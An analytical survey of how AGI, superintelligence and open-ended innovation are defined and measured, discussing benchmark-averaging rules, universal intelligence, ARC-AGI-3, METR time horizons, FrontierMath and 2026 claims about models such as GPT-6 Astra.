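Hendrycks and colleagues used the mean. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objected that the mean can hide a complete failure. He argued that people's mental abilities depend on one another, so poor working memory holds back reasoning. He proposed a family of averages that raises each score to a power p, takes the mean, then reverses the power. At p = 1 this is the ordinary mean. As p falls, weak scores count for more. The result becomes the geometric mean at p = 0 and approaches the lowest score as p becomes very negative. His final measure averages the results for every p between −1 and 1. On this measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%.

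These figures are less reliable than they look. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaced zeros with a tiny positive number. This gave GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16% instead of its true value of zero, and a replacement a thousand times smaller would have halved the 16%. He also points out that GPT-5's 24% is close to its scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult benchmark of visual puzzles, but these percentages are on different scales, so one low score doesn't confirm the other.

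The choice of average also affects which progress looks important. Fourati imagined a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% instead of 0% for storing memories and is otherwise identical. With Hendrycks and colleagues' domain scores, the arithmetic mean would rise from 57% to 60%, while the geometric mean would rise from 0% to about 54%.

In *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, Chojecki (2025) uses a rule closer to the minimum. He groups tests into families, such as planning or tool use, and takes the system's worst result in each. To reach a given level, the system has to pass a threshold in every family. Adding a test can therefore lower a system's score but never raise it. Morris and colleagues are more lenient. They expect that a system will need to reach a given level on a very high share of tasks, but probably not all, because people also fail at some tasks and are still generally intelligent.

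Human cases suggest that no single rule suits every purpose. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison, an American, could no longer form lasting memories of facts or events. He still scored above average on an intelligence test, but he needed other people's care for the rest of his life. Judging him only by his weakest ability would leave out what he could still do, and a high average would obscure how much help he needed.

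For innovation, whether the minimum or the mean score is the better measure depends on who else is in the laboratory. If a drug project has ten necessary steps and the system can do only nine, it can't finish the project alone, so the minimum is the right measure. With a chemist to do the tenth step, the same system might do most of the inventing, and the mean is more informative. A database could also make up for a poor memory. Hendrycks and colleagues test the underlying abilities separately because such workarounds can hide a weakness, but that weakness may not matter to a laboratory that only wants new drugs.

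### Generality and autonomy

Morris and colleagues rate generality separately from performance, but only as narrow or general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticized this. Their paper *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) proposed five levels of generality. More levels would help describe a system that can do all of a chemist's work but nothing else. Such a system is far broader than a chess program but isn't general in Legg's sense.

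A third scale measures autonomy in six levels. At the first, people do everything themselves. At the next three, AI serves in turn as a tool for small jobs, a consultant that gives substantial help when asked, and an equal collaborator. At the fifth, AI leads the work like an expert, while people guide it or do smaller parts. At the sixth, it works as a fully autonomous agent. Greater ability makes the higher levels possible, but people can still choose a lower one. For example, a chess program that can beat everyone can still be used as a training partner.

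The fifth level is close to delegated innovation. Even the sixth falls short of autonomous innovation, because Morris and colleagues assume that the agent acts in line with human aims and knows when to consult people. A machine could therefore reach the top of all three scales while people still chose the goals.

Definitions differ on whether a system must be autonomous. The OpenAI charter requires "highly autonomous" systems. Sarma and colleagues adopt a similar definition based on economically valuable work but emphasise measurable performance over the independent pursuit of goals. A program that answers every question superbly but never acts without instructions might meet their definition but not OpenAI's.

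### Definitions without a human yardstick

Human intelligence tests are relative. An IQ score ranks a person against other people, with 100 as the population average. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) argued that a relative scale would work badly for machines, whose abilities can differ by many orders of magnitude and change every year. They wanted an absolute measure that could apply to a fly, a person or a program.

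They began with an informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards. For example, it might toss two coins and reward the agent for guessing the number of heads. If the coins are fair, an agent that always guesses one head will be right half the time, and no agent can do better. Chess and the stock market are more complicated environments.

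The universal intelligence of an agent, written Υ(π), is its performance added up over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment that needs 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024 and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

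Without such a weighting, a sum over infinitely many environments could be infinite. Legg and Hutter favoured simple environments because they wanted to reward agents for preferring simple explanations. Intelligence tests already reward this preference. For example, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, and an answer of 58 would be marked wrong even though it follows from a more complicated formula that fits the same four numbers.

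The formula ranks narrow systems as most people would. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, could earn a high reward in one environment but would be useless in almost all others, so its universal intelligence is low. But nobody can calculate the score, because no procedure can find the shortest program for every environment, and there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter suggested testing agents on a large sample of environments and replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a computable measure that also counts running time. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes a test that samples programs in this way.

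A deeper problem, which approximation doesn't solve, is that the length of a program depends on the language it's written in. Switching languages might change an environment's complexity by 20 bits. A fixed difference of that size hardly matters for most uses of Kolmogorov complexity, but here it changes the environment's weight by a factor of about a million. For this reason, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective", even though Hutter had helped to invent it. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) also points out that the score depends almost completely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. Drug development surely needs far more than 100 bits to describe, so being good at it would barely raise the score.

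François Chollet, an AI researcher, proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill alone is a poor guide to intelligence, because a developer can produce almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same amount of practice on unforeseen tasks, Chollet's definition counts the one that becomes more skilled as more intelligent. A chemist who learns to recognise poisonous molecules from fifty examples would be more intelligent in this respect than a program that needs five million, even if the program eventually makes fewer mistakes.

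Chollet's formal definition compares systems with different starting points by adjusting for each system's prior knowledge, how much experience it had, and how far the test goes beyond the practice tasks. He defined these quantities using the lengths of shortest programs. For example, a task counts as a bigger leap if the shortest program that solves the practice examples contributes little to the shortest one that solves the test. His measure therefore can't be calculated directly, for the same reason Legg and Hutter's can't. It also requires a record of everything the system has experienced, which would be hard to compile for a language model and impossible for a person.

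Chollet's formula for intelligence contains no human score, but he held that intelligence always relates to some range of tasks, and he recommended testing general AI against human intelligence, with both starting from similar basic knowledge. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), an informal dialogue about his paper, accepts efficient learning as one sign of intelligence but questions whether it covers everything people mean by the word. Efficient learning also differs from innovation, since a very efficient learner might never invent anything.

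### Superhuman performance

Morris and colleagues define superhuman performance as doing better than 100% of humans. AlphaFold qualifies at a single task, because it predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence more accurately than top scientists. A system that outperformed all humans across a wide range of tasks would be an artificial superintelligence. It might also do things that people can't do at all, such as communicating with animals.

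Nobody can test every human, and a sample can easily miss the best performers. One percent of the world's adults is more than 50 million people, so a machine at the 99th percentile could still be worse than tens of millions of people. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge this and would want more evidence before drawing conclusions from such a score. For tasks with established rankings, such as chess, testers can compare the machine with the champions. It is much harder to identify the world's best manager or the person with the best ideas for new drugs.

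The philosopher Nick Bostrom set a higher standard in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, so narrowly beating the best person at most tasks would not be enough. He distinguished three forms:

- A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, Bostrom estimated, it could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.
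- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing group or system. The members need not be exceptional.
- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better at thinking, in roughly the way that people are better at it than other animals.

The three forms would suit different problems. Speed helps most when the work happens inside the machine, as in mathematics, and least when a cell culture takes a week to grow. A collective does well on problems that divide easily into parts, such as screening a million molecules. Quality matters when a problem needs an idea that no amount of ordinary thinking would reach. Bostrom expected that any one of them could eventually develop the other two, because each could work on building better minds.

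A digital system would probably combine them. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that argues against building superintelligence, describes the minimum as a large number of AGIs, each much more capable than the top human expert, that run at 100 times human speed, have enormous memories and coordinate extremely well.

Without the copies and the speed, a machine that surpasses every individual, as Good's would, may still fall short of human institutions. In 2015 two teams at the CERN laboratory published a joint measurement of the Higgs boson's mass in a paper with more than 5,000 authors. A single machine slightly better than the best of them could not have built the detectors or run them around the clock. Institutions also check each other's work for mistakes.

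Groups don't always outperform individuals, though. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each of their moves, and he won. A group's strength depends on how well it combines what its members know, and the same would be true of a group of AIs. A thousand copies of one model might all make the same mistake, which a thousand chemists with different training would be more likely to notice.

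In *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), Chojecki defines a superintelligence as a system that outperforms teams of experts in every family of tasks tested, when both work under the same conditions and price limits. For each family, testers take the average difference between the system's score and the team's, and divide it by the standard error, a measure of how much that average could vary by chance. A result of 2 or more would count as a win. The system must also keep improving itself at an increasing rate.

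Comparing AI with a panel of experts on a set of tests is a clearer standard than "better than everyone", but such a panel can't do everything a pharmaceutical industry does. The broadest comparison would be with humanity as a whole, including its libraries, universities and markets, but no one can benchmark all of that. Most research institutions also use AI now, so there is less and less purely human performance to compare with.

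### Does "human-level" have a fixed meaning?

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that "human-level intelligence" expresses a comparison between social groups and machines, and can't serve as a scientific definition. People differ in education, culture and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks or way to combine them. Even a representative person would be a poor model of general ability. People fail at large sums that a cheap calculator gets right, and they do well at conversation partly because they grew up surrounded by it.

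He supports this with mathematical results. One is that a system can qualify as AGI on one mixture of tasks and stop qualifying after an arbitrarily small change in the mixture. Suppose a system has to succeed on 99% of molecules, and it fails on all those that contain metal but succeeds on the rest. If exactly 1% of the molecules contain metal, the system passes, and if slightly more do, it fails. This is a problem for anyone who wants a permanent yes-or-no answer. But any test with a pass mark has borderline cases, and the system's success rate has hardly changed.

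No computer program can correctly decide, for every possible AI system, whether that system is an AGI, so a machine can't always verify its own generality. Researchers can still test a particular system on a sample of tasks and report how likely the result is to be wrong, as they do with medicines.

Majumdar's own framework provides the reply to his objection. He holds that claims about AGI become meaningful once they specify the tasks, how often each one occurs, the scoring rule and the resources allowed. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, similarly argues that a phrase such as "better than the average human" depends on several unstated choices, which its users should make explicit. Depending on these choices, the same system may or may not be an AGI. He doubts that better evidence will ever settle which definition is right, since people disagree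 about which abilities matter, and some companies have money at stake in the answer.

A measure can be useful without such an agreement. In the eighteenth century, James Watt wanted to compare his steam engines with the horses they would replace. Horses vary a great deal, but he fixed one horsepower at 33,000 foot-pounds of work per minute, so engineers could compare engines without arguing about what a typical horse was like. The drug laboratory could likewise report that, on 500 molecules nobody had tested before, its system predicted toxicity more accurately than 19 out of 20 chemists with ten years' experience, when each had the same published research and one hour per molecule. Other researchers could check that claim, and a critic who thought the chemists needed a week could rerun the test with that limit.

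## Do today's AI systems meet those definitions?

In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in Nature that large language models already have human-level general intelligence, and they explained what they meant by the term. In September the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia made similar claims around the release of the model GPT-6 Astra, and by November Elon Musk was claiming superintelligence. None of these three businessmen explained what they meant by the terms they used.

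### The exchange in Nature

Chen and colleagues started from an informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They thought that people usually demand more of machines. Erika Johnson, who described the argument for UC San Diego, writes that they didn't think a general intelligence had to be perfect, master every field, work like a human brain or exceed human ability.

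They also pointed out that people judge each other's intelligence from conversation and problem solving, without looking inside anyone's head. They wanted to judge machines in the same way and, since no single test is decisive, sorted the evidence into three tiers:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation
- **Expert level:** gold-medal results at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning
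- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific breakthroughs

Chen and colleagues concluded that the best models had reached the first two tiers. In a UC San Diego experiment, for example, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real people. Chen and colleagues did not require the third tier because very few humans reach it.

The Daily Nous philosophy blog post *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes several of their answers to objections. Critics say that language models act only when prompted, but the Oracle of Delphi also spoke only when asked. Models have no bodies, but people would still call an alien intelligent if it communicated only by radio. Models need far more examples than a child does, but a chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took one year. Models also state falsehoods confidently,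 as people with false memories do.

At least two of these answers have weaknesses. The philosopher Daniel Story objected in a comment on the post that moving a body is among the things humans do with their minds, so the alien could be intelligent and still fail Chen and colleagues' own definition. The chess comparison works for a game with millions of recorded positions, but a laboratory studying a new disease may have only fifty results to learn from, which makes slow learning a handicap.

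Tim Maudlin, another philosopher, objected to the whole method. In principle, a table that listed a good reply to every possible conversation could pass any typed test, and nobody would call the table intelligent. He concluded that behaviour is evidence of intelligence only when combined with what people know about its source. Maudlin acknowledged that such a table would be larger than the visible universe, so language models can't work that way, but they could still have seen the answers to particular tests.

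*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus's reply in Nature, argues that benchmark success is not general intelligence. Benchmarks isolate narrow skills, and companies increasingly train their models on the tests or on similar material. In medical studies the paper cites, models stayed accurate when key information was missing, which suggests that they had not been using it. They also became unreliable after small changes to the questions.

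They also argued that the same behaviour can come from very different processes. Psychologists once trained pigeons to pick out photographs containing people, and the birds succeeded even with new ones, but this didn't show that pigeons could reason flexibly. In one study, language models and people often agreed about which news outlets were reliable, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgement while the models stayed confident.

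Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. That estimate depends on how quickly firms adopt AI as well as on what AI can do, and it predates the models of 2026. Their argument about processes is hard to reconcile with the definition by Legg and Hutter, which they cite as a standard. That definition counts only what an agent achieves, so an agent that used a strange process would qualify if it succeeded widely enough. Their best argument is that models fail when tasks change, which researchers can test with tasks that no model has seen.

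### The claims about Astra

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He was less definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he said that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but it hadn't happened like that. He said the model that crossed most people's threshold might be the previous one, Astra or the next.

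Three days after the release, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. He credited Astra and promised 400,000 more of the processors that his company sells for building such models, according to TNW's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). TechSpot (2026) noted that he had already declared that AGI had arrived once that year, based on popular AI agents. Marcus answered that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*.

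The AGI Society, which represents researchers in the field, checked Astra against the tests proposed since Alan Turing's in 1950. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) concluded that no test is generally accepted. For some older tests, the only evidence came from earlier GPT models. These tests include the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by originating something that its designers can't account for. The comparison also includes ten tasks chosen by Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who would treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Forrester objects that several of the ten look more like tests of superintelligence.

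OpenAI reported many other scores for Astra, including 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These percentages alone don't show whether Astra performs at a human level, because a skilled office worker might score 30% or 90% on the same tasks. Someone has to test people on those tasks before the scores can count as evidence about AGI.

The AGI Society also warned against combining the achievements of different systems. In the same week, OpenAI announced a proposed proof that would solve a famous problem about fluid flow, but an internal model more capable than Astra had produced it, and Astra had only helped check it.

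### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, comes closest to testing the objection that models succeed only at familiar tasks. It consists of 135 simple turn-based games, each with several levels. The player learns which actions are available but gets no instructions, and has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and make a plan.

For ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, 458 members of the public played the games at a test centre in San Francisco, with one attempt at each. The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, by which it means only that at least two people beat each one. In its records for the 25 public games, players completed the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried the easiest game completed it, but only two of fourteen completed one of the hardest.

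The score depends on how many actions a player needs. ARC Prize first compared this number with the second-best human's on each level, but switched to the median because one lucky run could set the standard. The median includes only people who completed the level, so a score of about 100% means learning as efficiently as a typical successful player, which is better than a typical person but worse than the best. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

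When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, every leading model tested scored below 1%, according to R&D World. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. On the day Astra was released, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for it, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference came from the harness. Between moves, the standard harness discards the model's private reasoning and keeps only the notes the model writes. The second harness preserves the reasoning and condenses it when it gets too long. OpenAI had found in July that these two changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admitted that TNW had made the same comparison, and gave 62.7% as the like-for-like figure.

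The standard harness treats every company's model alike, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to manage with it. But people remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the second harness, which preserves the model's reasoning, is arguably closer to the conditions in which the human testers played. Astra scored at least 96.7% with the second harness, even on its lowest setting for reasoning effort, and between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard one. Most of its failures with the standard harness probably came from losing track of what it had learned, not from being unable to understand the games.

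In a run with the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, quoted by OpenAI, called this "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". The run that scored 99.9% cost about $18,800, which is at least $171 per game even if it covered all 110 games that aren't public. The human testers, by comparison, received about $13 per game, plus $5 for each one they completed.

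Counting actions also leaves out everything a player learned beforehand. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Joscha Bach, who thinks a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to take in the entire internet. But adults bring decades of experience to a new game, and nobody has a good way to compare the two kinds of preparation.

ARC Prize said it was not claiming Astra was AGI. The games have fixed rules, no element of chance, and a definite end. Players have to discover the goal, but a designer chose it. Astra's result is strong evidence against the view that models can only repeat familiar patterns, but it is still a case of task superiority.

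### Working on longer tasks

The research organisation METR measures the length of task that a model can complete. It pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mainly in software, and records how long they take. Models then attempt the same tasks. They usually succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a skilled person needs, and k sets how steeply p falls as t grows. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon.

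The horizon is much shorter at higher reliability. If h is 16 hours and k is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a four-hour task, but it reaches 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found a similar ratio for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with horizons of about an hour at 50% and a quarter of an hour at 80%. Even 80% is low for work with many steps. If a project has ten steps and each independently succeeds 80% of the time, all ten succeed about 11% of the time.

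METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 214 minutes. In May 2026, METR reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. To estimate the horizon, researchers need plenty of tasks that the model fails about half the time, and METR has too few that are long enough. The true figure for Mythos could be 20 hours or 100, and a much better model might get the same result.

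A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 16 hours, though a model may finish them in one. It doesn't show that the model is better than people, because the human times only measure how long the tasks are. METR's tasks have clear instructions and mostly automatic scoring, whereas a chemist in the drug laboratory may spend a month finding out that the original question was a bad one.

### Research mathematics

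FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. Professional mathematicians wrote its hardest part, Tier 4, as short research projects whose final answers a program can check. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. Epoch later found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and released a corrected version in June 2026, with 43 problems in Tier 4.

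Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4. It then solved the last problem that no AI had managed, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). A saturated benchmark can no longer distinguish between the best systems. Each Tier 4 problem is worth more than two percentage points, so the next model can beat Astra's score by only one problem.

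The problems come from many specialities, and a typical mathematics professor would probably fail most of them, so Astra's result is likely to be superhuman in breadth. But it is limited as evidence about research, partly because FrontierMath is scored on final answers, whereas mathematicians have to prove their results and decide which questions are worth asking. Epoch also disclosed in 2025 that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and had access to many of the problems and solutions, so a result on an independent set would be more convincing.

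### Which definitions do they meet?

The table applies the main definitions to the evidence available in November 2026.

| Definition | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Yes | Models match or beat an unskilled person on most cognitive tasks |
| Chen and colleagues' first two tiers | Probably | Conversation and olympiad results are clear, but practical reasoning is disputed |
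| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Unknown | Requires comparisons with the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks |
| Above the median in ten faculties (Burnell and colleagues) | Unknown | Requires the same tests for models and a representative sample of adults |
| AGI score of 100% (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Not by GPT-5 | GPT-5 scored 57%, and Astra needs its own test |
| Learning any human skill as efficiently as people do (ARC Prize) | Not shown | Astra did so in simple games |
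| Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Not shown | Benchmarks cover few jobs and often lack human scores |
| Doing every task better and more cheaply than workers | No | People still do many physical tasks better, and Astra cost more than the game testers |
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | Unknown | Nobody can calculate the score, and it has no human threshold |
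| Superintelligence (Bostrom) | No | Requires greatly exceeding people in virtually all domains |

Some researchers set an even lower bar. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI arrived with the first large language models. Like Morris and colleagues, he treats generality and skill as separate, so he counts those early models as general even though they were barely articulate. On this view, AI was already general before Astra's release, which made it more skilled.

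Whether Astra passes Hendrycks and colleagues' test may depend on whether keeping notes counts as storing long-term memories. GPT-5 scored zero on that part of the test. Brockman told Stratechery that it doesn't matter whether a system stores memories in its network or in a file of notes, as long as it can learn and adapt. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 partly support his view, since it learned new games with the help of preserved reasoning. But the games are short, and a drug laboratory would need a system that can still use what it learned three years ago.

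Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI at work, made the most recent attempt to apply a stated definition. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. Mollick then tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released after Astra. It turned a small keyboard into a game console without published instructions. Asked to start a business, it screened 22 ideas and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues of a newsletter for equipment sellers. Mollick concluded that the model "almost" meets his definition, because it still falls well behind people at important parts of many tasks. He was the only user in these trials, which had no comparison group, and his definition leaves out most actual jobs.

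Because these abilities are so uneven, a single verdict may not be useful. An article in Science, summarised by CHIA, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, suggests asking whether a system has the right strengths and weaknesses for a particular role. The drug laboratory could then ignore a system's inability to drive a car, but would have to consider any tendency to sound confident when the evidence is weak.

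The claims of superintelligence began on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. Two days later Elon Musk wrote that superintelligence had arrived. He named no model and gave no evidence, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). News' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026) reports a more cautious claim from Alexandr Wang of Meta, that superintelligence "is arriving" and that AI could soon become clearly superhuman at improving itself.

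The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied to Musk that cars still can't drive themselves in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours (NDTV, *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*, 2026). His example counts against Bostrom's definition only if driving is a cognitive task, and several definitions of AGI exclude physical work. Musk's example covers only one field, while Bostrom's definition requires nearly all of them. If other mathematicians confirm the proof, it could belong in Chen and colleagues' third tier, but placing it there would also require knowing how much of it came from Alpöge, and Riemann had chosen the problem 167 years earlier.

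## How does open-ended innovation differ from solving set tasks?

A set task comes with a goal and a way to score the result. When the drug laboratory asks its system which of 500 molecules are poisonous, people have already decided that toxicity matters and how to judge the answers. An innovation can change both the goal and the scoring. Before people knew that bacteria cause disease, no doctor could have asked a chemist for an antibiotic. Once antibiotics existed, doctors had a new problem, resistance, and a new standard for judging drugs.

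Researchers call a process open-ended if it keeps producing new things indefinitely. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) distinguishes this from complexity, noting that a closed system can be complex, while an open-ended one allows true novelty. Chess is complex, but its rules determine every possible position in advance. *A Matter of Time* (2026) adds that a fixed system can follow many paths through a predefined space of possibilities, but strong open-endedness requires a system to change the rules that determine what it can reach next.

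*Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) argues that a system can get better at making predictions in one language without gaining the ability to construct a better language. For example, a doctor who classified fevers by their symptoms could improve for a lifetime without arriving at the idea of a germ. To construct a better language, a system has to notice that its present way of describing things is inadequate, produce a successor, and go on reasoning with it.

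A change in a system's space of possibilities is hard to test for, because it depends on how someone describes the system. A laboratory that discovers germs has new concepts but obeys the same laws of physics as before, so a critic could say that its space of possibilities never changed. One way to avoid this problem is to ask what an observer of the laboratory finds new.

### Surprise and learning

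Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, defined an open-ended system as one whose products are both novel and learnable for a particular observer. They call the products artifacts, and these can be anything from scientific papers to strategies for a game. The definition works as follows:

1. The observer sees the artifacts that the system has produced up to time t.
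2. From these, the observer predicts the artifact that will appear at a later time T.
3. A number called the loss, ℓ(t, T), measures how wrong the prediction is.

The system is novel if, for every t and every later T, there is a still later time T′ at which

E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

Here E means the average over anything random. If the observer stops learning at time t, there is always something further ahead that they would predict even less well.

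The system is learnable if, for every T and any two earlier times t < t′,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

An observer who has seen more of the history therefore predicts the same artifact better.

The simplest loss that meets both conditions is ℓ(t, T) = T − t. Someone who has read a laboratory's first ten papers would have a loss of 2 on the twelfth paper and 10 on the twentieth, so the papers are novel. If they had read the first fifteen, their loss on the twentieth would be 5, so the papers are also learnable.

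Random static on a television isn't open-ended, even though nobody can predict the individual dots. Once a viewer has learned that every brightness is equally likely, their average prediction error is the same for the next frame as for one a year from now, so the static is no longer novel. If someone keeps switching to channels with new, arbitrary patterns, each channel may be a surprise, but the earlier ones don't help anyone predict the next, so the sequence isn't learnable.

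A finite library can be open-ended only for a while. Hughes and colleagues imagine a person reading a fixed copy of Wikipedia in order of difficulty. At first the articles are surprising, and each one helps with later ones. Eventually the reader's memory fills up and they forget what a derivative is, so the article on the chain rule is harder than it would have been earlier, and the library is no longer learnable. If they read only about a narrow subject such as elliptic curve cryptography, they could finish every article, and nothing left to read would be novel.

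Hughes and colleagues apply the same reasoning to language models, arguing that a model trained on a fixed collection of text can't keep surprising an observer who has learned to predict that text. They acknowledge that companies retrain their models on new data, and that a model might combine ideas in an open-ended way if something outside it checks the results. Their argument therefore applies to a frozen model on its own, and much less to an agent that can test its ideas in a laboratory.

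AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is one of their positive examples. The artifacts are the successive versions of its strategy during training. These were novel to expert players, who could improve their results against AlphaGo by studying how it played. But training kept producing versions that beat even players who had studied it.

The best-known example of AlphaGo's originality is its 37th move in the second game of its March 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. It placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals would hardly ever have played at that stage. AlphaGo's model of human play gave the move a probability of about one in ten thousand. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals studied the move afterwards. One move can't show that a process is open-ended, because the definition concerns a whole sequence, but this one surprised experts and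 they could learn from it.

Go has a finite number of positions, so a perfect strategy exists, and an observer who knew it would find nothing new in AlphaGo's play. A system can also produce novel and learnable results without having explored everything important. Researchers later found strategies that beat similar superhuman Go programs and were simple enough for amateurs to learn.

Throughout its training, AlphaGo had the single goal of winning at Go, which people had set and could score. A system can therefore meet the definition while only doing a set task. The definition requires results to stay surprising and learnable, but it doesn't specify who chooses the goal or whether the goal can change, so a system that meets it isn't necessarily innovating autonomously.

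Human science fits the definition more naturally. Hughes and colleagues describe a student who follows the work of another laboratory. A student who knows only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict, quantum mechanics harder, and modern particle physics harder still, but studying each helps the student predict the next. The student attends to a paper's methods and ignores its font. The loss in the definition represents this choice by determining which features of an artifact the observer tries to predict.

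Taken literally, the definition is too strict for real science, because it requires every additional paper to make every later paper easier to predict. A single fraudulent result could break that rule. Hughes and colleagues suggest a weaker version, in which a longer history only rarely makes predictions worse.

In another respect the definition is too lenient, because it doesn't specify how much harder to predict the later artifacts must be. Suppose the loss is 1 − 2^−(T−t). It keeps rising as T increases, but it reaches 0.999 after ten more papers and can never exceed 1, so almost all the surprise would come at the beginning. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) deals with this problem in a related setting. It calls an environment open-ended if an agent can keep improving only by continuing to acquire useful information, at a rate that doesn't fall to zero.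 Unlimited rewards are not enough, because a game could award more points each time a player pressed the same button and still leave nothing to learn after the first few rounds.

No finite record can prove that a process will continue forever, so Hughes and colleagues also count systems that are open-ended only for a limited period. One example is AdA, an agent that learned to play games in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks. It kept gaining unexpected abilities for about a month of training before the novelty began to level off.

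### Must superhuman AI be open-ended?

The title of Hughes and colleagues' paper makes a stronger claim than the definition does. Their argument has three steps:

1. A superhuman AI can, by definition, do a wide range of tasks at a level that no human can match.
2. People and societies accumulate knowledge and technology through open-ended invention.
3. A superhuman AI must therefore be open-ended.

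Whether the third step follows depends on what counts as a task. A system could beat everyone at every task people have already set and then do nothing further. If the tasks include "keep making discoveries for fifty years", the conclusion follows, but only because the definition of superhuman already included it.

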